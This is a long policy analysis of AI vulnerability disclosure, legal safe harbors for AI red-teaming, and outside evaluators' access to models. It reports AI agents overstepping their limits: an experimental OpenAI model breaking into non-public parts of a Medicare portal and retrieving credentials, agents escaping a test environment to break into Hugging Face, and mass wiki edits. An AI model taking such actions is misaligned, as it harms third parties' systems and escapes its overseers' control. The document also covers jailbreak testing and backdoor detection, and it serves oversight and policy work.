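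The researchers also compared the policies with 320 public incidents through 2024 that involved companies in their sample. Discrimination, toxic content and misinformation made up 41% of the incidents, but only 5% of the companies accepted reports about them. Several large companies gave a lot of attention to model theft and adversarial examples (inputs altered to fool a model), though each of these problems accounted for less than a tenth of the incidents.

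This mismatch is probably somewhat exaggerated. The incidents come from a database that relies on press coverage and public submissions, and a chatbot's offensive answer makes an easier news story than a stolen model. A company may also fix a data leak without anyone outside hearing of it. But even if the true share of content problems were half the share in the database, it would still be far out of proportion to the number of companies willing to take reports about them.

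### Whether abuse is a flaw or part of the product

Companies have reasons for excluding these problems. Google's policy says that abuse risks "are often inherent to product features", that a jailbreak affects only the user's own session, and that preventing every one may be infeasible. OpenAI's policy said that problems with a model's safety were not standalone vulnerabilities that the company could fix directly. Piao and colleagues offer a comparison in the companies' favour: nobody expects a spell-checker to stop working when the user is writing something abusive.

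That is a decent argument against paying for every bad answer. Without such a limit, a bounty could attract thousands of variations on one weakness, and the company might be unable to fix any of them permanently. But the company can still read reports it doesn't pay for. The comparison with a spell-checker also fails when a chatbot supplies something the user did not already have. A jailbreak that produces instructions for a weapon endangers people other than the user.

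A company that has no direct fix for a failure can still filter outputs, limit a feature or warn its users. It can also define a class of abuse narrowly enough to pay people to report it. Anthropic, for example, has set up a bounty for universal jailbreaks, which work across many kinds of forbidden request.

Piao and colleagues reply that statements like OpenAI's suggest companies are selling products they admit they cannot fix, or at least not directly. They compare this with the software industry's old habit of shipping first and repairing later. They recommend that companies provide a dedicated way to report harmful content, track the trends, and share enough data for outsiders to study the harm, but they do not insist that bounties cover such content.

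### When a developer's own system does the harm

Disclosure rules are usually written for finders who have caused no damage. In June 2026, an OpenAI model broke into an Australian government website, which made the company both the finder of a vulnerability and the party responsible for an incident.

During internal training and evaluation, OpenAI asked an experimental model to research government spending on medicines for skin conditions in Victoria. When the model struggled to find the figures, it got into non-public parts of a statistics portal for Medicare, the national health insurance scheme. IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026) reports OpenAI's account that the model ran commands, retrieved internal files and wrote files of its own. OpenAI found no evidence that the model had accessed anyone's medical records. The company did not intend to release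 the model.

Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) gives a timeline of the disclosure, based on documents tabled in parliament. OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach by 12 August. On 10 September, 84 days after the break-in and at least 29 days after recording it, the team emailed an address that Services Australia, the agency running the portal, keeps for cybersecurity tips from the public. Staff there saw the message almost 36 hours later and confirmed the vulnerability on 15 September. The news reached the prime minister's office nine days after the email.

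This was close to the procedure in OpenAI's *Outbound coordinated disclosure policy* (2025), which covers vulnerabilities the company finds in other people's software. Staff validate a finding, a security engineer reviews it, and the report generally goes through the recipient's normal channel. Those steps make sense for a vulnerability that nobody has exploited. But Services Australia had already had an intruder, so it needed to preserve its logs, find out what the model had changed, and check whether anyone else had got in the same way.

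ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took 'way too long'* reports that OpenAI explained the gap between discovery and notice by saying it had been "validating and investigating the facts". The facts were still unsettled after a month. The email of 10 September said there was no evidence that the model had accessed credentials, the passwords and keys that let people into a system, but OpenAI's account of 28 September listed credentials among the things the model had retrieved. An early notice, marked as incomplete and corrected later, would have served the agency better. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, accepted this at a parliamentary hearing in October, saying the company had learned that it was better to inform people even with partial information, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026).

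Telling people early can create unnecessary work for them. Infobae's *OpenAI notificó a más de 100 organizaciones sobre la actividad maliciosa* (2026) reported that OpenAI had notified more than 100 organisations about its agents' activity by 26 September. OpenAI said that a notice did not mean anyone's system had been compromised, but each recipient still has to investigate. In the Medicare case, the deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, called the impact "relatively minor", according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*. But Services Australia could not begin assessing the breach until it knew about it. A security team may spend a few days on a false alarm, but a system can stay vulnerable for months if nobody tells the team about a problem.

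A developer in this position therefore owes the affected organisation more than an ordinary finder does. As soon as it has credible evidence, it should contact someone with the authority to act. It should provide a record of what its agent did and when, say what it does not yet know, and send corrections as they come. Alerting the organisation within two days seems achievable because, according to The News International's *OpenAI admits 'not good enough' response to Australia government hacks*, OpenAI alerted the New South Wales government to another breach within 48 hours. Publication can wait until the organisation has secured its system.

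The duty to disclose is less clear when an agent causes trouble without breaking into anything. OpenAI's agents reportedly made more than 15,000 edits to a German coding wiki, and the company did not disclose it. After the story came out, OpenAI said that neither it nor the wider AI community had a clear standard for reporting such behaviour, according to a statement reproduced in Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident*. OpenAI published a voluntary framework on 16 September. Under it, staff report misbehaviour to senior safety and alignment leaders, who decide whether to investigate further, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents*.

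That leaves the company judging its own conduct. OpenAI and Anthropic both told Australia's parliament in October that they currently decide for themselves whether to notify victims and would welcome a law requiring them to do so. In November the government said it would introduce one in 2027, with a regulator able to impose penalties, according to CNA's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach*.

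## Permission to test: contracts, computer-crime law and safe harbors

A tester who asks a chatbot for dangerous advice 200 times to measure how often it complies can look to the company like someone who wants the advice. Many developers' terms of service prohibit both uses. Good-faith testers aim to find and report flaws and take care not to harm anyone, but good faith does not give them permission to test. They may lose their accounts, be sued or, less probably, be prosecuted.

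### What a tester risks

Losing the account is the most likely of these risks. A developer's usage policy lists forbidden uses, and its terms of service make that policy binding, so the developer can close the account of anyone who breaches it. Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues (2024) reported in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* that OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney had all suspended the accounts of people doing public-interest research. The paper withholds most of the details to keep the researchers anonymous.

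The safe harbor proposal describes the case of Reid Southen, an artist who investigated with the AI critic Gary Marcus whether Midjourney's image generator plagiarised existing pictures. Midjourney repeatedly suspended his account without warning or explanation. It gave no refunds, so the suspensions soon cost him hundreds of dollars, and he had difficulty opening new accounts because the company also blocked credit cards and email addresses. Southen later co-wrote the proposal, so its description of his case is not neutral, but it shows what a ban can cost someone who has no institution to cover the expense. A ban can also interrupt unrelated work that depends on the same model.

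A developer can also sue for breach of contract or under two American statutes. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) covers people who access a computer without authorisation or exceed their authorised access. Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA) prohibits bypassing technical measures that control access to copyrighted works, including software. Prosecutors can bring criminal charges under both, although violating section 1201 is a crime only if done wilfully and for commercial advantage or private financial gain.

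Neither statute clearly applies to someone who types unusual prompts into their own account. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court held that people exceed their authorised access when they enter parts of a computer that are off limits to them, not when they use permitted access for a forbidden purpose. On that reading, a tester who gets a chatbot to give false legal advice is fairly safe from prosecution under the CFAA, but one who gets an AI agent to open another customer's files is at much greater risk. The court left open whether a contract alone can put part of a computer off limits.

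Longpre and colleagues argue that the legal risk is real, citing companies and prosecutors that have used the CFAA against security researchers. Their example from AI is weaker. OpenAI argued that The New York Times's tests of its model amounted to hacking, but it did so to defend itself against the newspaper's copyright suit, not to sue a safety tester. A researcher without a lawyer may not find that distinction reassuring. Midjourney's terms at the time warned users that if they knowingly infringed copyright and this cost the company money, "we're going to come find You and collect that money from You". That warning could apply to testers, because showing that an image generator copies protected characters almost always requires getting it to copy some.

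Fear of these consequences affects what people test. The researchers who made the proposal, and colleagues they spoke to, said they chose milder attacks over more dangerous ones and shared results only with close contacts. Much of their work concentrated on Meta's Llama 2, which they could download and run without risking an account, and on OpenAI's models, partly because OpenAI often enforced its rules loosely. These accounts illustrate how the deterrent works, but they come from informal conversations among people who had decided to do the research anyway, so they cannot be used to estimate how many others were deterred. In a roughly comparable case, more than 100 researchers reportedly stopped studying the social media platform X because they feared that Elon Musk would sue them.

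### The 2024 proposal

In March 2024, Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues asked developers to make two voluntary commitments to testers: a legal safe harbor, which is a promise not to sue, and a technical safe harbor, which protects testers' accounts. Testers need both because a company that has promised not to sue can still lock them out of their accounts. More than 350 people signed an open letter supporting the proposal.

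Under the legal commitment, the company would not bring a DMCA claim against a good-faith tester and would treat the research as authorised under the CFAA. It would also waive any contract terms that prohibit the research, but only for that purpose. If someone else sued the tester, the company would make it known that the tester had acted in good faith.

Under the technical commitment, the company would make all reasonable efforts not to penalise the accounts of good-faith testers. It would not limit research because it conflicts with the company's interests. It would offer an access programme with independent and timely review of applications, let suspended testers appeal through a transparent process, and restore their accounts if they had acted in good faith.

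In return, testers would follow rules much like those of software disclosure, usually keeping their findings confidential for 90 days. If a flaw exposed other people's data, they would stop testing, report it immediately and delete their copies. The main difference from software practice is the scope, which covers any behaviour that the company's usage policy disallows, including hate speech and misinformation.

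The proposal also compared seven developers' policies. Stanford HAI, summarising the results, concluded that none of them offered comprehensive protection. The comparison found large differences in how the companies treated suspended users:

| Developer | Had suspended researchers | Gave users any justification for enforcement | Had an appeals process |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Yes | No | Yes |
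| Google | None known | Yes | None found |
| Anthropic | Yes | No | None found |
| Inflection | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Meta | None known | No | None found |
| Midjourney | Yes, the most | No | Yes |
| Cohere | None known | No | None found |

An appeals process guaranteed little protection, since Midjourney had one and still suspended Southen's account repeatedly. The absence of known suspensions is also weak evidence that a company tolerated testing, especially for Meta, whose model people could test on their own machines.

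Some of the companies already had legal safe harbors, but these mostly covered conventional security problems such as breaking into an account. Meta and Anthropic also reserved "final and sole discretion" to decide whether a tester had acted in good faith. Testers cannot rely much on this protection, because the company can withdraw it by changing its mind about their motives. Longpre and colleagues considered removing that discretion the most important condition of a legal safe harbor.

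After reading a draft of the proposal, OpenAI extended its safe harbor to "model vulnerability research" and "academic model safety research", although it remained unclear exactly what those phrases covered. In June 2024, *A Safe Harbor for AI Researchers* (Klyman, Kapoor and Longpre, 2024) presented the case for such protection to US policymakers. It noted that Congress encourages companies to protect security research but that AI safety research did not yet have the same support.

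### What OpenAI and Anthropic offer testers

By early 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic still kept fairly tight control of outside testing, according to CyberScoop's *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support 'good faith' AI research*. OpenAI selects members of its red-teaming network from applicants, commissions the work, and assigns it to members it chooses. Some members take part for as little as five to ten hours a year. A separate programme covers safety and misuse. These arrangements permit selected people to do particular work but do not give them a general right to test. OpenAI's public safety bounty is open to a wider group but excludes most jailbreaks.

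Anthropic's disclosure policy is open to anyone, but its rules fit software better than AI. Research counts as good faith if its "sole purpose" is to identify a reportable vulnerability. Looking for a data leak meets that definition, but measuring whether Claude gives worse medical advice to women does not clearly meet it, because such a flaw would probably not be a vulnerability.

The policy also limits testers to the minimum needed to show that a vulnerability exists. That limit works for a leaking database, but a tester who must stop at a chatbot's first failure cannot estimate how often it fails. A better rule would allow as many trials as the measurement requires, perhaps with a cap on the load they place on the service.

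Anthropic says it fully supports researchers' right to publish and only wants to coordinate the timing. But under its terms, testers may not disclose a vulnerability to third parties or the public without notice from the company. Read strictly, this means a tester who finds a jailbreak that works on chatbots from Anthropic and four other companies could not alert those four companies the same day. An exception for other affected developers and for coordinators such as CERT/CC would solve this problem without making the details public.

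### The Justice Department's policy

A company's promise not to sue does not bind prosecutors. In May 2022, the US Justice Department announced that federal prosecutors should not charge people under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) for good-faith security research. The department defines this as accessing a computer solely to test, investigate or correct a security flaw or vulnerability, in a way designed to avoid harm, and using the results primarily to promote security or safety.

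That definition covers a tester who checks whether strangers can extract prescriptions from a pharmacy's chatbot, but probably not one who checks whether the chatbot recommends overdoses. Ilona Cohen, HackerOne's chief legal and policy officer, told CyberScoop that the department's language "doesn't necessarily apply to all AI research". HackerOne had asked the department for further guidance on AI and was still waiting for it when HackerOne released its own framework in January 2026.

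This gap probably matters less when testers only converse with a system through their own accounts, because a prosecutor would struggle to present a conversation about painkillers as computer fraud. It matters more when studying bias or safety means getting past a technical barrier, because the tester then has the legal exposure of a security researcher without the same reassurance. The policy also guides only federal prosecutors. States have their own computer-crime laws, companies can still sue, and a later administration can change the policy without going through Congress.

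### The failed copyright exemption

Every three years, the US Copyright Office considers which activities to exempt from section 1201's ban on bypassing technical protections. A petition filed in 2023 asked for an exemption that would let researchers investigate bias in generative AI. The proposal later expanded to cover research into the "trustworthiness" of AI systems, and the Office held a hearing on it on 17 April 2024. The chairman of the Senate Intelligence Committee urged the Office to extend its existing exemption for security research to AI safety. NTIA (2024), the Commerce Department agency that advises the Office on exemptions, had concerns beyond AI. It complained that software vendors were using access controls to resist research that could reveal flaws in their products.

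The Office rejected the proposal in October 2024 (IPWatchdog, *Copyright Office Denies Proposed AI Security Research Exemption in Triennial Rulemaking*, 2024). Petitioners must show that the ban itself is harming them or will do so within three years. Shira Perlmutter, then head of the Office, found that the researchers' difficulties came from other parties' control of online platforms, so an exemption "would not ameliorate their concerns" (Bloomberg Law, *Copyright Office Rejects Hacking Exemption for AI Bias Research*). In Southen's dispute with Midjourney, for example, the company could close the account under its own terms, and no change to copyright law would have required the company to reopen it.

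A Copyright Office official later stressed that the Office had not judged whether the research was desirable. The request "simply was not within the scope of 1201", the official said, according to Law360's *AI Researchers Lose Bid For DMCA Anti-Hacking Carveout*.

Some supporters of AI testing nevertheless welcomed the ruling. The Hacking Policy Council, which campaigns for legal protection of security research, had also asked the Office to confirm that common methods of testing AI do not violate section 1201. The Office did so, according to the Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *A Partial Win for AI Red Teaming from the Copyright Office*. Testers whose methods do not violate section 1201 do not need an exemption from it. Cohen likewise argued in *A Partial Victory for AI Researchers* that the decision had reduced the legal risk.

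The council and HackerOne had both lobbied for this clarification, so they had reason to present it as a success. The argument is sound but limited, because a court could disagree with the Office's reading and the clarification doesn't address contracts or suspended accounts. If anything, the ruling strengthens the case for asking companies to change their terms, because it identifies their control of the platforms as the main obstacle.

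The next Section 1201 exemptions will take effect in October 2027. The U.S. Copyright Office sorted the requests for new or expanded exemptions into ten classes on 28 October 2026, according to its *Tenth Triennial Section 1201 Proceeding, 2027 Cycle*. That summary does not mention AI research. Supporters have until 7 December 2026 to submit evidence, opponents have until 22 February 2027, and supporters can reply until 22 March.

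The existing exemption for good-faith security research will probably continue until October 2030. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Petitions to Renew Prior Exemptions* lists it, and the Office intends to recommend renewing every current exemption except one for repairing medical devices, which it will examine further. Researchers who have to break a technical lock to find a vulnerability in an AI product may therefore have protection, but they cannot count on it if they break the lock to study discrimination.

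### HackerOne's safe harbor for AI research

In 2022, HackerOne introduced a standard safe-harbor promise that its customers can make to security researchers. In January 2026, HackerOne (2026) added a separate one for AI research, covering attempts to bypass safeguards, unintended outputs and other model behaviour. HackerOne's guidance sets out how companies that adopt it should interpret their commitments.

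- The company recognises good-faith AI research as authorised. This is the most valuable clause under the CFAA, because liability depends on a lack of authorisation. It also covers safety problems that are not security vulnerabilities, which the Justice Department's policy may not.
- The company will not take legal action over that research. Other companies and prosecutors remain free to act.
- The company grants limited exemptions from restrictive terms of service. HackerOne's announcement does not promise that a tester's account will stay open or that the company will restore it after a mistaken ban.
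- The company will support the tester if a third party brings a claim over authorised research. The announcement does not say that this includes legal fees.
- The protection applies only to AI systems that the company owns or controls. A shop that builds a chatbot on another developer's model can authorise tests of the shop's product but cannot speak for the developer. Nor does adopting the safe harbor add any product to the list that the company has opened to testing.
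- The company should not decide alone whether a tester acted in good faith. The two sides should try to agree and, if they cannot, look to established practice. This improves on the "sole discretion" that Meta and Anthropic kept in 2024, but it names nobody to settle the dispute.
- The company cannot withdraw the protection retroactively, and it should apply by default, without the tester having to accept terms when submitting a report. Most testing happens before there is anything to report, so a promise that began with the report would leave much of the work unprotected.

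The framework is mainly a legal safe harbor. It deals with lawsuits more thoroughly than with the suspensions that testers are likelier to face.

New HackerOne programmes get the 2022 safe harbor by default, but companies have to opt in to the one for AI, according to HackerOne's guidance. Once a company has opted in, it can opt out only through HackerOne's staff. Adopters display a badge on their programme page, so testers can check before they start. The launch announcement named no adopters. It listed Anthropic, Uber and the US Department of Defense among HackerOne's customers, but a company can use the platform for bounties without adopting this safe harbor.

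### Britain and the European Union

An American company's promise not to sue under American statutes does not settle a tester's legal position in other countries. Britain's Computer Misuse Act 1990 makes unauthorised access a crime, and Parliament wrote it without a defence for good-faith research, so written authorisation from the system's owner is especially valuable in Britain.

A 2013 European Union directive requires member states to criminalise serious cases of illegal access, but each country writes its own criminal law. Since 2023, Belgium has offered unusually broad protection to people who look for vulnerabilities without the owner's permission, provided they act proportionately, report quickly to the owner and the national cybersecurity authority, and do not publish without the authority's consent. Companies cannot revoke this protection, but like the American policy, it concerns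 security vulnerabilities, so a study of biased hiring advice would fit it poorly.

### Whether abusers would hide behind a safe harbor

Companies reasonably worry that people will abuse these promises. Someone who wants help with fraud or a weapon can claim to be doing research, and their prompts may be identical to a real tester's.

The objection has little force against a legal safe harbor. Longpre and colleagues, following an earlier proposal for social media, would make protection depend on what testers do rather than who they are. To rely on it, testers would have to show afterwards that they had followed the rules, which a fraudster who used the answers to rob people could not do. Neither this review nor a lawsuit can undo harm already done. Companies stop dangerous answers mainly through filters and suspensions, and they could still use both after promising not to sue.

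Protecting testers' accounts is harder, because the company often has to decide whether to suspend one after seeing only the prompts. One option is to have testers register in advance. To keep companies from favouring friendly researchers, the proposal would let universities, government bodies and nonprofits approve the testers. Each organisation would have its own access keys, which the company could trace, and would answer for any misuse. The University of Michigan has already served as an intermediary for researchers studying Meta's user data.

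Registration would probably keep out most impostors, but also some of the people public evaluation is meant to include. An independent artist like Southen might not find a university willing to take responsibility for the work. Companies could also choose only a few partners and leave out their critics, a risk noted in the proposal. Tests on registered accounts might not show what the public gets, because those accounts could have weaker filters than ordinary ones, and a company that knows which accounts belong to testers could treat them differently.

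The alternative is for companies to suspend suspicious accounts as usual and review the decision quickly. The tester would hand over a research plan, a log of the prompts and any report already sent to the company. An impostor could write a plausible plan after being caught, so it would help if testers could file a short plan beforehand, without waiting for approval. Longpre and colleagues similarly suggest combining advance registration with appeals. Ideally, they would have an independent party review the decisions, and they want companies to commit to answering access applications within a set time and giving reasons.

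Wrongly granting an appeal would usually do limited damage, because the impostor would get back only an ordinary account with the ordinary filters. A determined person might have obtained one anyway by signing up under another name. But a two-month wait for an answer could end a real tester's whole project. This is a reason to make appeals fast and the standard of proof fairly generous, at least for research into bias, false advice or privacy.

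When a single successful answer could help somebody build a biological weapon, the company has good reason to vet testers before they start, as OpenAI does in its private biology bounty, and the testers' loss of independence is easier to justify. Someone posing as a researcher would gain almost nothing from a study of whether a chatbot gives tenants the wrong eviction deadline, so anyone willing to follow the rules should be able to do one.

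## Access: what outside evaluators can see, for how long and on what terms

Permission protects a tester's account, but the tester still sees only what a customer sees. That is enough for some questions, such as how often a pharmacy's chatbot recommends a dangerous dose, and the result applies directly to the pharmacy's customers. An ordinary account is much less useful for finding out whether the underlying model could help somebody make a weapon, because a refusal may come from a filter, from training, or from the model's inability to answer. The test also comes too late to influence the decision to release the product.

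### From prompts to internals

Charnock and colleagues divide access to a model into black-box, grey-box and white-box access.

With black-box access, evaluators send prompts and read the outputs, as customers do, but they may start before release and use versions that customers never get. One such version is a "helpful-only" model, which has not been trained to refuse. If it cannot answer a question about a pathogen, the finished product probably could not give much of an answer even if someone got past its refusal. Evaluators may also be able to switch off filters and read the reasoning that a model writes before it answers. METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on roughly these terms in June. OpenAI supplied the final model, a "railfree" version and the model's raw reasoning through an API, along with answers to a questionnaire.

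A black-box tester can find only the behaviour that their prompts bring out, and nobody can try every prompt. Grey-box access also shows part of the model's working. A language model writes by giving each possible next word a probability and then choosing one. Suppose the pharmacy's chatbot has written "take up to" and the next word will be the number of tablets. If the evaluator can see that the dangerous number has a log-probability of −3.5, its chance of appearing is e^−3.5, or about 3%. A single query gives an estimate that would otherwise take hundreds of trials. This helps less when the model reasons at length first, because the probability depends on everything written so far and the evaluator still has to sample different lines of reasoning.

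Grey-box access also includes fine-tuning, which is further training on the evaluator's own data. Evaluators can use it to test whether a little extra training brings out an ability that refusals conceal. This test matters most for models that customers can fine-tune themselves or download. Grey-box access is riskier for developers because word probabilities can reveal details such as the model's size, and an attacker could use a leaked set of training examples that brings out dangerous behaviour.

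White-box access also lets an evaluator read and change the model's activations, which are the numbers the network computes as it processes an input. With this access, an evaluator can look for a backdoor, a hidden behaviour triggered by a secret phrase, without guessing the phrase. Charnock and colleagues cite studies of open models in which white-box methods uncovered behaviour that prompting had missed. As of January 2026, they knew of no external evaluator who had tried such methods on a closed model.

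Evaluators need access to a company's records, internal systems and people to find out whether staff read the alerts from their monitoring systems, or whether somebody overruled an objection to a release. They cannot learn this from the model, even with complete access to it.

### Three access levels and the EU code

The European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which companies choose whether to sign, asks signatories to give external evaluators "appropriate" access. It does not specify what that means in practice, although it mentions three standards: best practice, the state of the art, and more innovative processes. Charnock and colleagues propose an access level for each:

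| | AL1 | AL2 | AL3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard in the code | Best practice | State of the art | More innovative |
| Model access | Black-box, including helpful-only versions and filters switched off | Adds fine-tuning, word probabilities and the filters' responses | Adds activations and direct access to the filters |
| Information | System prompt, sensitive topics in the training data, how the safeguards work and perform | Adds the methods behind the company's own tests and the settings of the deployed system | Adds a breakdown of the training data and full internal test reports |
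| Time | At least 20 business days | At least 20 business days | More than 20 business days |
| Might suit | Minor updates and low-risk models | Significant jumps in capability | Releases that depend on the result |

The mapping is the researchers' own reading, and they acknowledge that the code leaves room for disagreement. They also warn that following best practice or the state of the art does not guarantee compliance.

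The researchers describe AL1 as black-box access with "minimal information", but it includes a helpful-only model, details of the safeguards and four weeks to work, which is more than many evaluators get. They think leading companies can clearly provide AL2 because the security risks are manageable. For example, a company can keep the model on its own servers and let evaluators use it through an API.

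Tying "appropriate" to what the industry already does has a weakness, because if every company withholds the same information, withholding it remains the state of the art. Charnock and colleagues put no more training data in AL2 than in AL1, partly because no leading company appeared to have disclosed more. A rule based on the question the evaluator has to answer would avoid this problem. An evaluator who has to say whether a model learned about dangerous pathogens needs to know what the training data contained on that subject, whatever other companies have shared.

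### Time, AEF-1 and the Astra test

Extra access is of little use to evaluators without time to use it. Charnock and colleagues write that in one to three weeks, evaluators can usually run existing benchmarks and basic red teaming, which find the obvious problems, but rarely have time to build new tests, adapt old ones or rerun tests that failed for technical reasons. Evaluators of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and 4.5 had about a week. Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies what AI systems can do, told NPR that outside evaluators often get 10 to 14 days' notice before a release.

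Deeper access can partly compensate for a short evaluation. For example, evaluators who can see word probabilities need fewer trials to get precise estimates. But a rushed evaluator will not get through hundreds of pages of internal documents. Even with all those documents, the evaluator would struggle to find a backdoor by prompting alone.

A longer test may require the developer to delay a release and assign staff to help. The model may also change during the four weeks, so that the version on sale differs slightly from the one the evaluators examined. Evaluators could do most of the work on an early version and repeat the most important tests on the final one.

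AEF-1, a voluntary standard from an industry group called the AI Evaluator Forum, sets "minimum operating conditions" for outside evaluations. It calls for enough technical access to assess whatever the evaluation is about. It also recommends that developers share relevant information, such as the system prompt, training details, their own test results and known vulnerabilities. Evaluators who adopt it answer a list of questions about their working conditions and conflicts of interest.

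SecureBio gave one set of answers, about its test of OpenAI's Astra. OpenAI had agreed to five business days of access. SecureBio reduced the scope of its assessment and received four business days, or six calendar days counting a weekend. AEF-1 says 20 or more days are often necessary.

This shows that an evaluator can do little with a standard that developers have not promised to meet. SecureBio could either refuse to start, which would have left Astra with one fewer test, or accept the terms and disclose them, which was probably the better choice. Readers who know the test lasted four days can treat a reassuring result as weaker evidence, since a dangerous ability that is hard to bring out could easily go undetected in that time. The short test weakens a worrying result much less, because one reproducible demonstration is enough to show that the ability exists, however quickly somebody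 found it.

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who wants legal requirements for outside evaluation, told NPR that the companies "have all the bargaining power". Developers that sign the EU code have at least accepted that 20 business days is appropriate for most evaluations. A similar commitment in each evaluation contract, with a duty to publish the reason for any shortfall, would give evaluators a contract term to cite when a release date changes.

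### Evaluators inside the company

Embedded evaluators can test systems that no API exposes, such as those that monitor a company's own AI agents. In March 2026, one METR employee spent three weeks at Anthropic looking for weaknesses in some of these systems. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* describes this as the first embedded assessment of a leading AI developer. METR found several weaknesses, some of which it considered "highly non-obvious" without specific knowledge of Anthropic's infrastructure.

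METR and Redwood Research, another safety nonprofit, tried a similar arrangement at OpenAI from 21 July to 11 August. Reuters reported that each sent one researcher, who could see internal code and documentation and speak to some technical staff. Both researchers had an escort on site and used OpenAI's devices, which never left the premises. OpenAI received a full 61-page report, but the public got only a broad summary. The company could redact sensitive information, and the evaluators could not independently disclose those redactions. The evaluators found weaknesses, which OpenAI says it has fixed, but they have not verified the fixes.

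The escort and device requirements are easier to defend than the secrecy about redactions. AI companies worry that evaluators will carry proprietary information to rivals, and physical controls let a company show visitors material it would never send to an outside computer. But a reader who does not know what a company removed cannot tell whether the missing passages would change the conclusion.

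The same two nonprofits investigated a separate incident at OpenAI that summer, in which the company's agents escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. OpenAI limited the investigation to the week of the attack, although the agents had been active for two months, according to *After OpenAI's bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash* in The Indian Express. The researchers had two days on site at first, and six in total after OpenAI agreed to further visits. They could not query the model involved or directly access the relevant infrastructure data.

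Findings from short visits also go out of date quickly. The monitoring exercise covered OpenAI's system as it stood on or before 21 July, when the company was still expanding it. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* therefore recommends a continuous presence, like that of bank and nuclear inspectors in the United States, with detailed public reports at least every three months. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has promised embedded evaluators ongoing access.

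### OpenAI's four assessors

On 12 September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised independent evaluators "employee-like access". On 16 November, *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced OpenAI's agreements with four organisations, each with a specific task. The company presented the agreements as support for its commitments under a voluntary White House accord. In the table, a checkpoint is a saved version of a model from partway through training.

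| Assessor | What it examines | What it can see | What it can publish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could covertly work against their developer, and whether OpenAI would notice | Selected models, checkpoints, training data and monitoring records; approved staff | Two reports, with redactions |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest training run based on rewards, including any its own tests missed | Checkpoints, transcripts and monitoring records from that run | Findings, with redactions |
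| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Selected models, tests, results and safety documents; approved researchers | Findings, but none about models used only inside OpenAI |
| Goodfire | What a model's internals reveal during training | Model internals, through Goodfire's own analysis tools | Lessons and findings, though the work is mainly for OpenAI's researchers |

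This goes well beyond what evaluators get through an API. Apollo has a team of six inside the company for four months and can examine rewards and reasoning from training. These might reveal that a model learned to hide misbehaviour, even if it later stopped showing any sign of it. Goodfire appears to have a kind of access to a closed model that, as of January, Charnock and colleagues had not seen anyone try, although Goodfire is closer to a contractor helping OpenAI than to an outside check on the company.

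OpenAI's assessors still have less access than an employee. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* reasonably defines employee-level access as seeing what a senior alignment researcher or an employee doing similar risk work would see, plus anything else evaluators request unless the company gives a specific reason to refuse. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, told NPR for *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* that none of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages and only two seem to be allowed to talk to employees. Mother Jones, whose parent company is suing OpenAI over copyright, reported that in many cases OpenAI also approves the individual members of the assessors' teams.

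The interview rules may be the most damaging restriction. OpenAI selects the employees Apollo can interview, though Apollo can suggest others. If an unlisted employee approaches an assessor, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Someone who thinks a manager ignored a safety warning is unlikely to say so on those terms. Von Arx said that employees help evaluators find their blind spots. Employees approved by the company are least likely to help with blind spots the company shares.

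The tasks also leave gaps. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thezvi welcomes the programme and the choice of assessors but points out that none of the four will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that METR's task was narrower than the survey METR had proposed. Transluce's first assessment lasts only six weeks, with a follow-up of about eight weeks intended for early 2027.

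OpenAI told NPR that there were no standards for embedded evaluations and that it expected to deepen the relationships over time. It said assessors can ask to speak to employees not on the approved list and can seek official statements about things they learn informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads this work at OpenAI, said the company was giving deep access to the tools and models most important for assessing its safety claims.

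A company has good reasons not to open every Slack channel, since the messages include personal matters and business plans unrelated to safety. But the lack of an agreed standard does not explain much of the gap between the access OpenAI promised and its published terms, because detailed proposals for embedded access were available by September and Altman had already chosen the words "employee-like". Tomek Korbak, who was OpenAI's technical contact for the Hugging Face investigators before the company fired him, called that promise "an awkward overpromise". Korbak is hardly neutral, but the published terms support his criticism. OpenAI could partly address it by opening the channels where staff discuss safety tests and incidents, and by letting any employee speak to an assessor in confidence.

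### What evaluators may publish

The right to publish differs from one arrangement to the next, even when the developer and the evaluator are the same. METR disclosed at the top of its post on GPT-5.6 Sol that it had tested the model under a standard non-disclosure agreement and that OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve the post. METR had better terms for its study of AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) opens by stating that, except where noted, the companies redacted nothing important to its conclusions. METR and Redwood could not make such a disclosure independently after their summer exercise at OpenAI.

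Apollo's agreement improves on that exercise. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence behind a conclusion, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can then explain how the removal affects its conclusions and the reader's ability to judge them. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* reports that OpenAI can also withhold material from the assessors because of security, intellectual property or technical difficulty, but not just because it looks bad.

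Apollo can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. This rule protects OpenAI from rumours, but it also lets the company prevent Apollo from publishing a true account that no document supports. Apollo can, however, say publicly when OpenAI declines to confirm something and explain how that limits its conclusions, which is an important safeguard.

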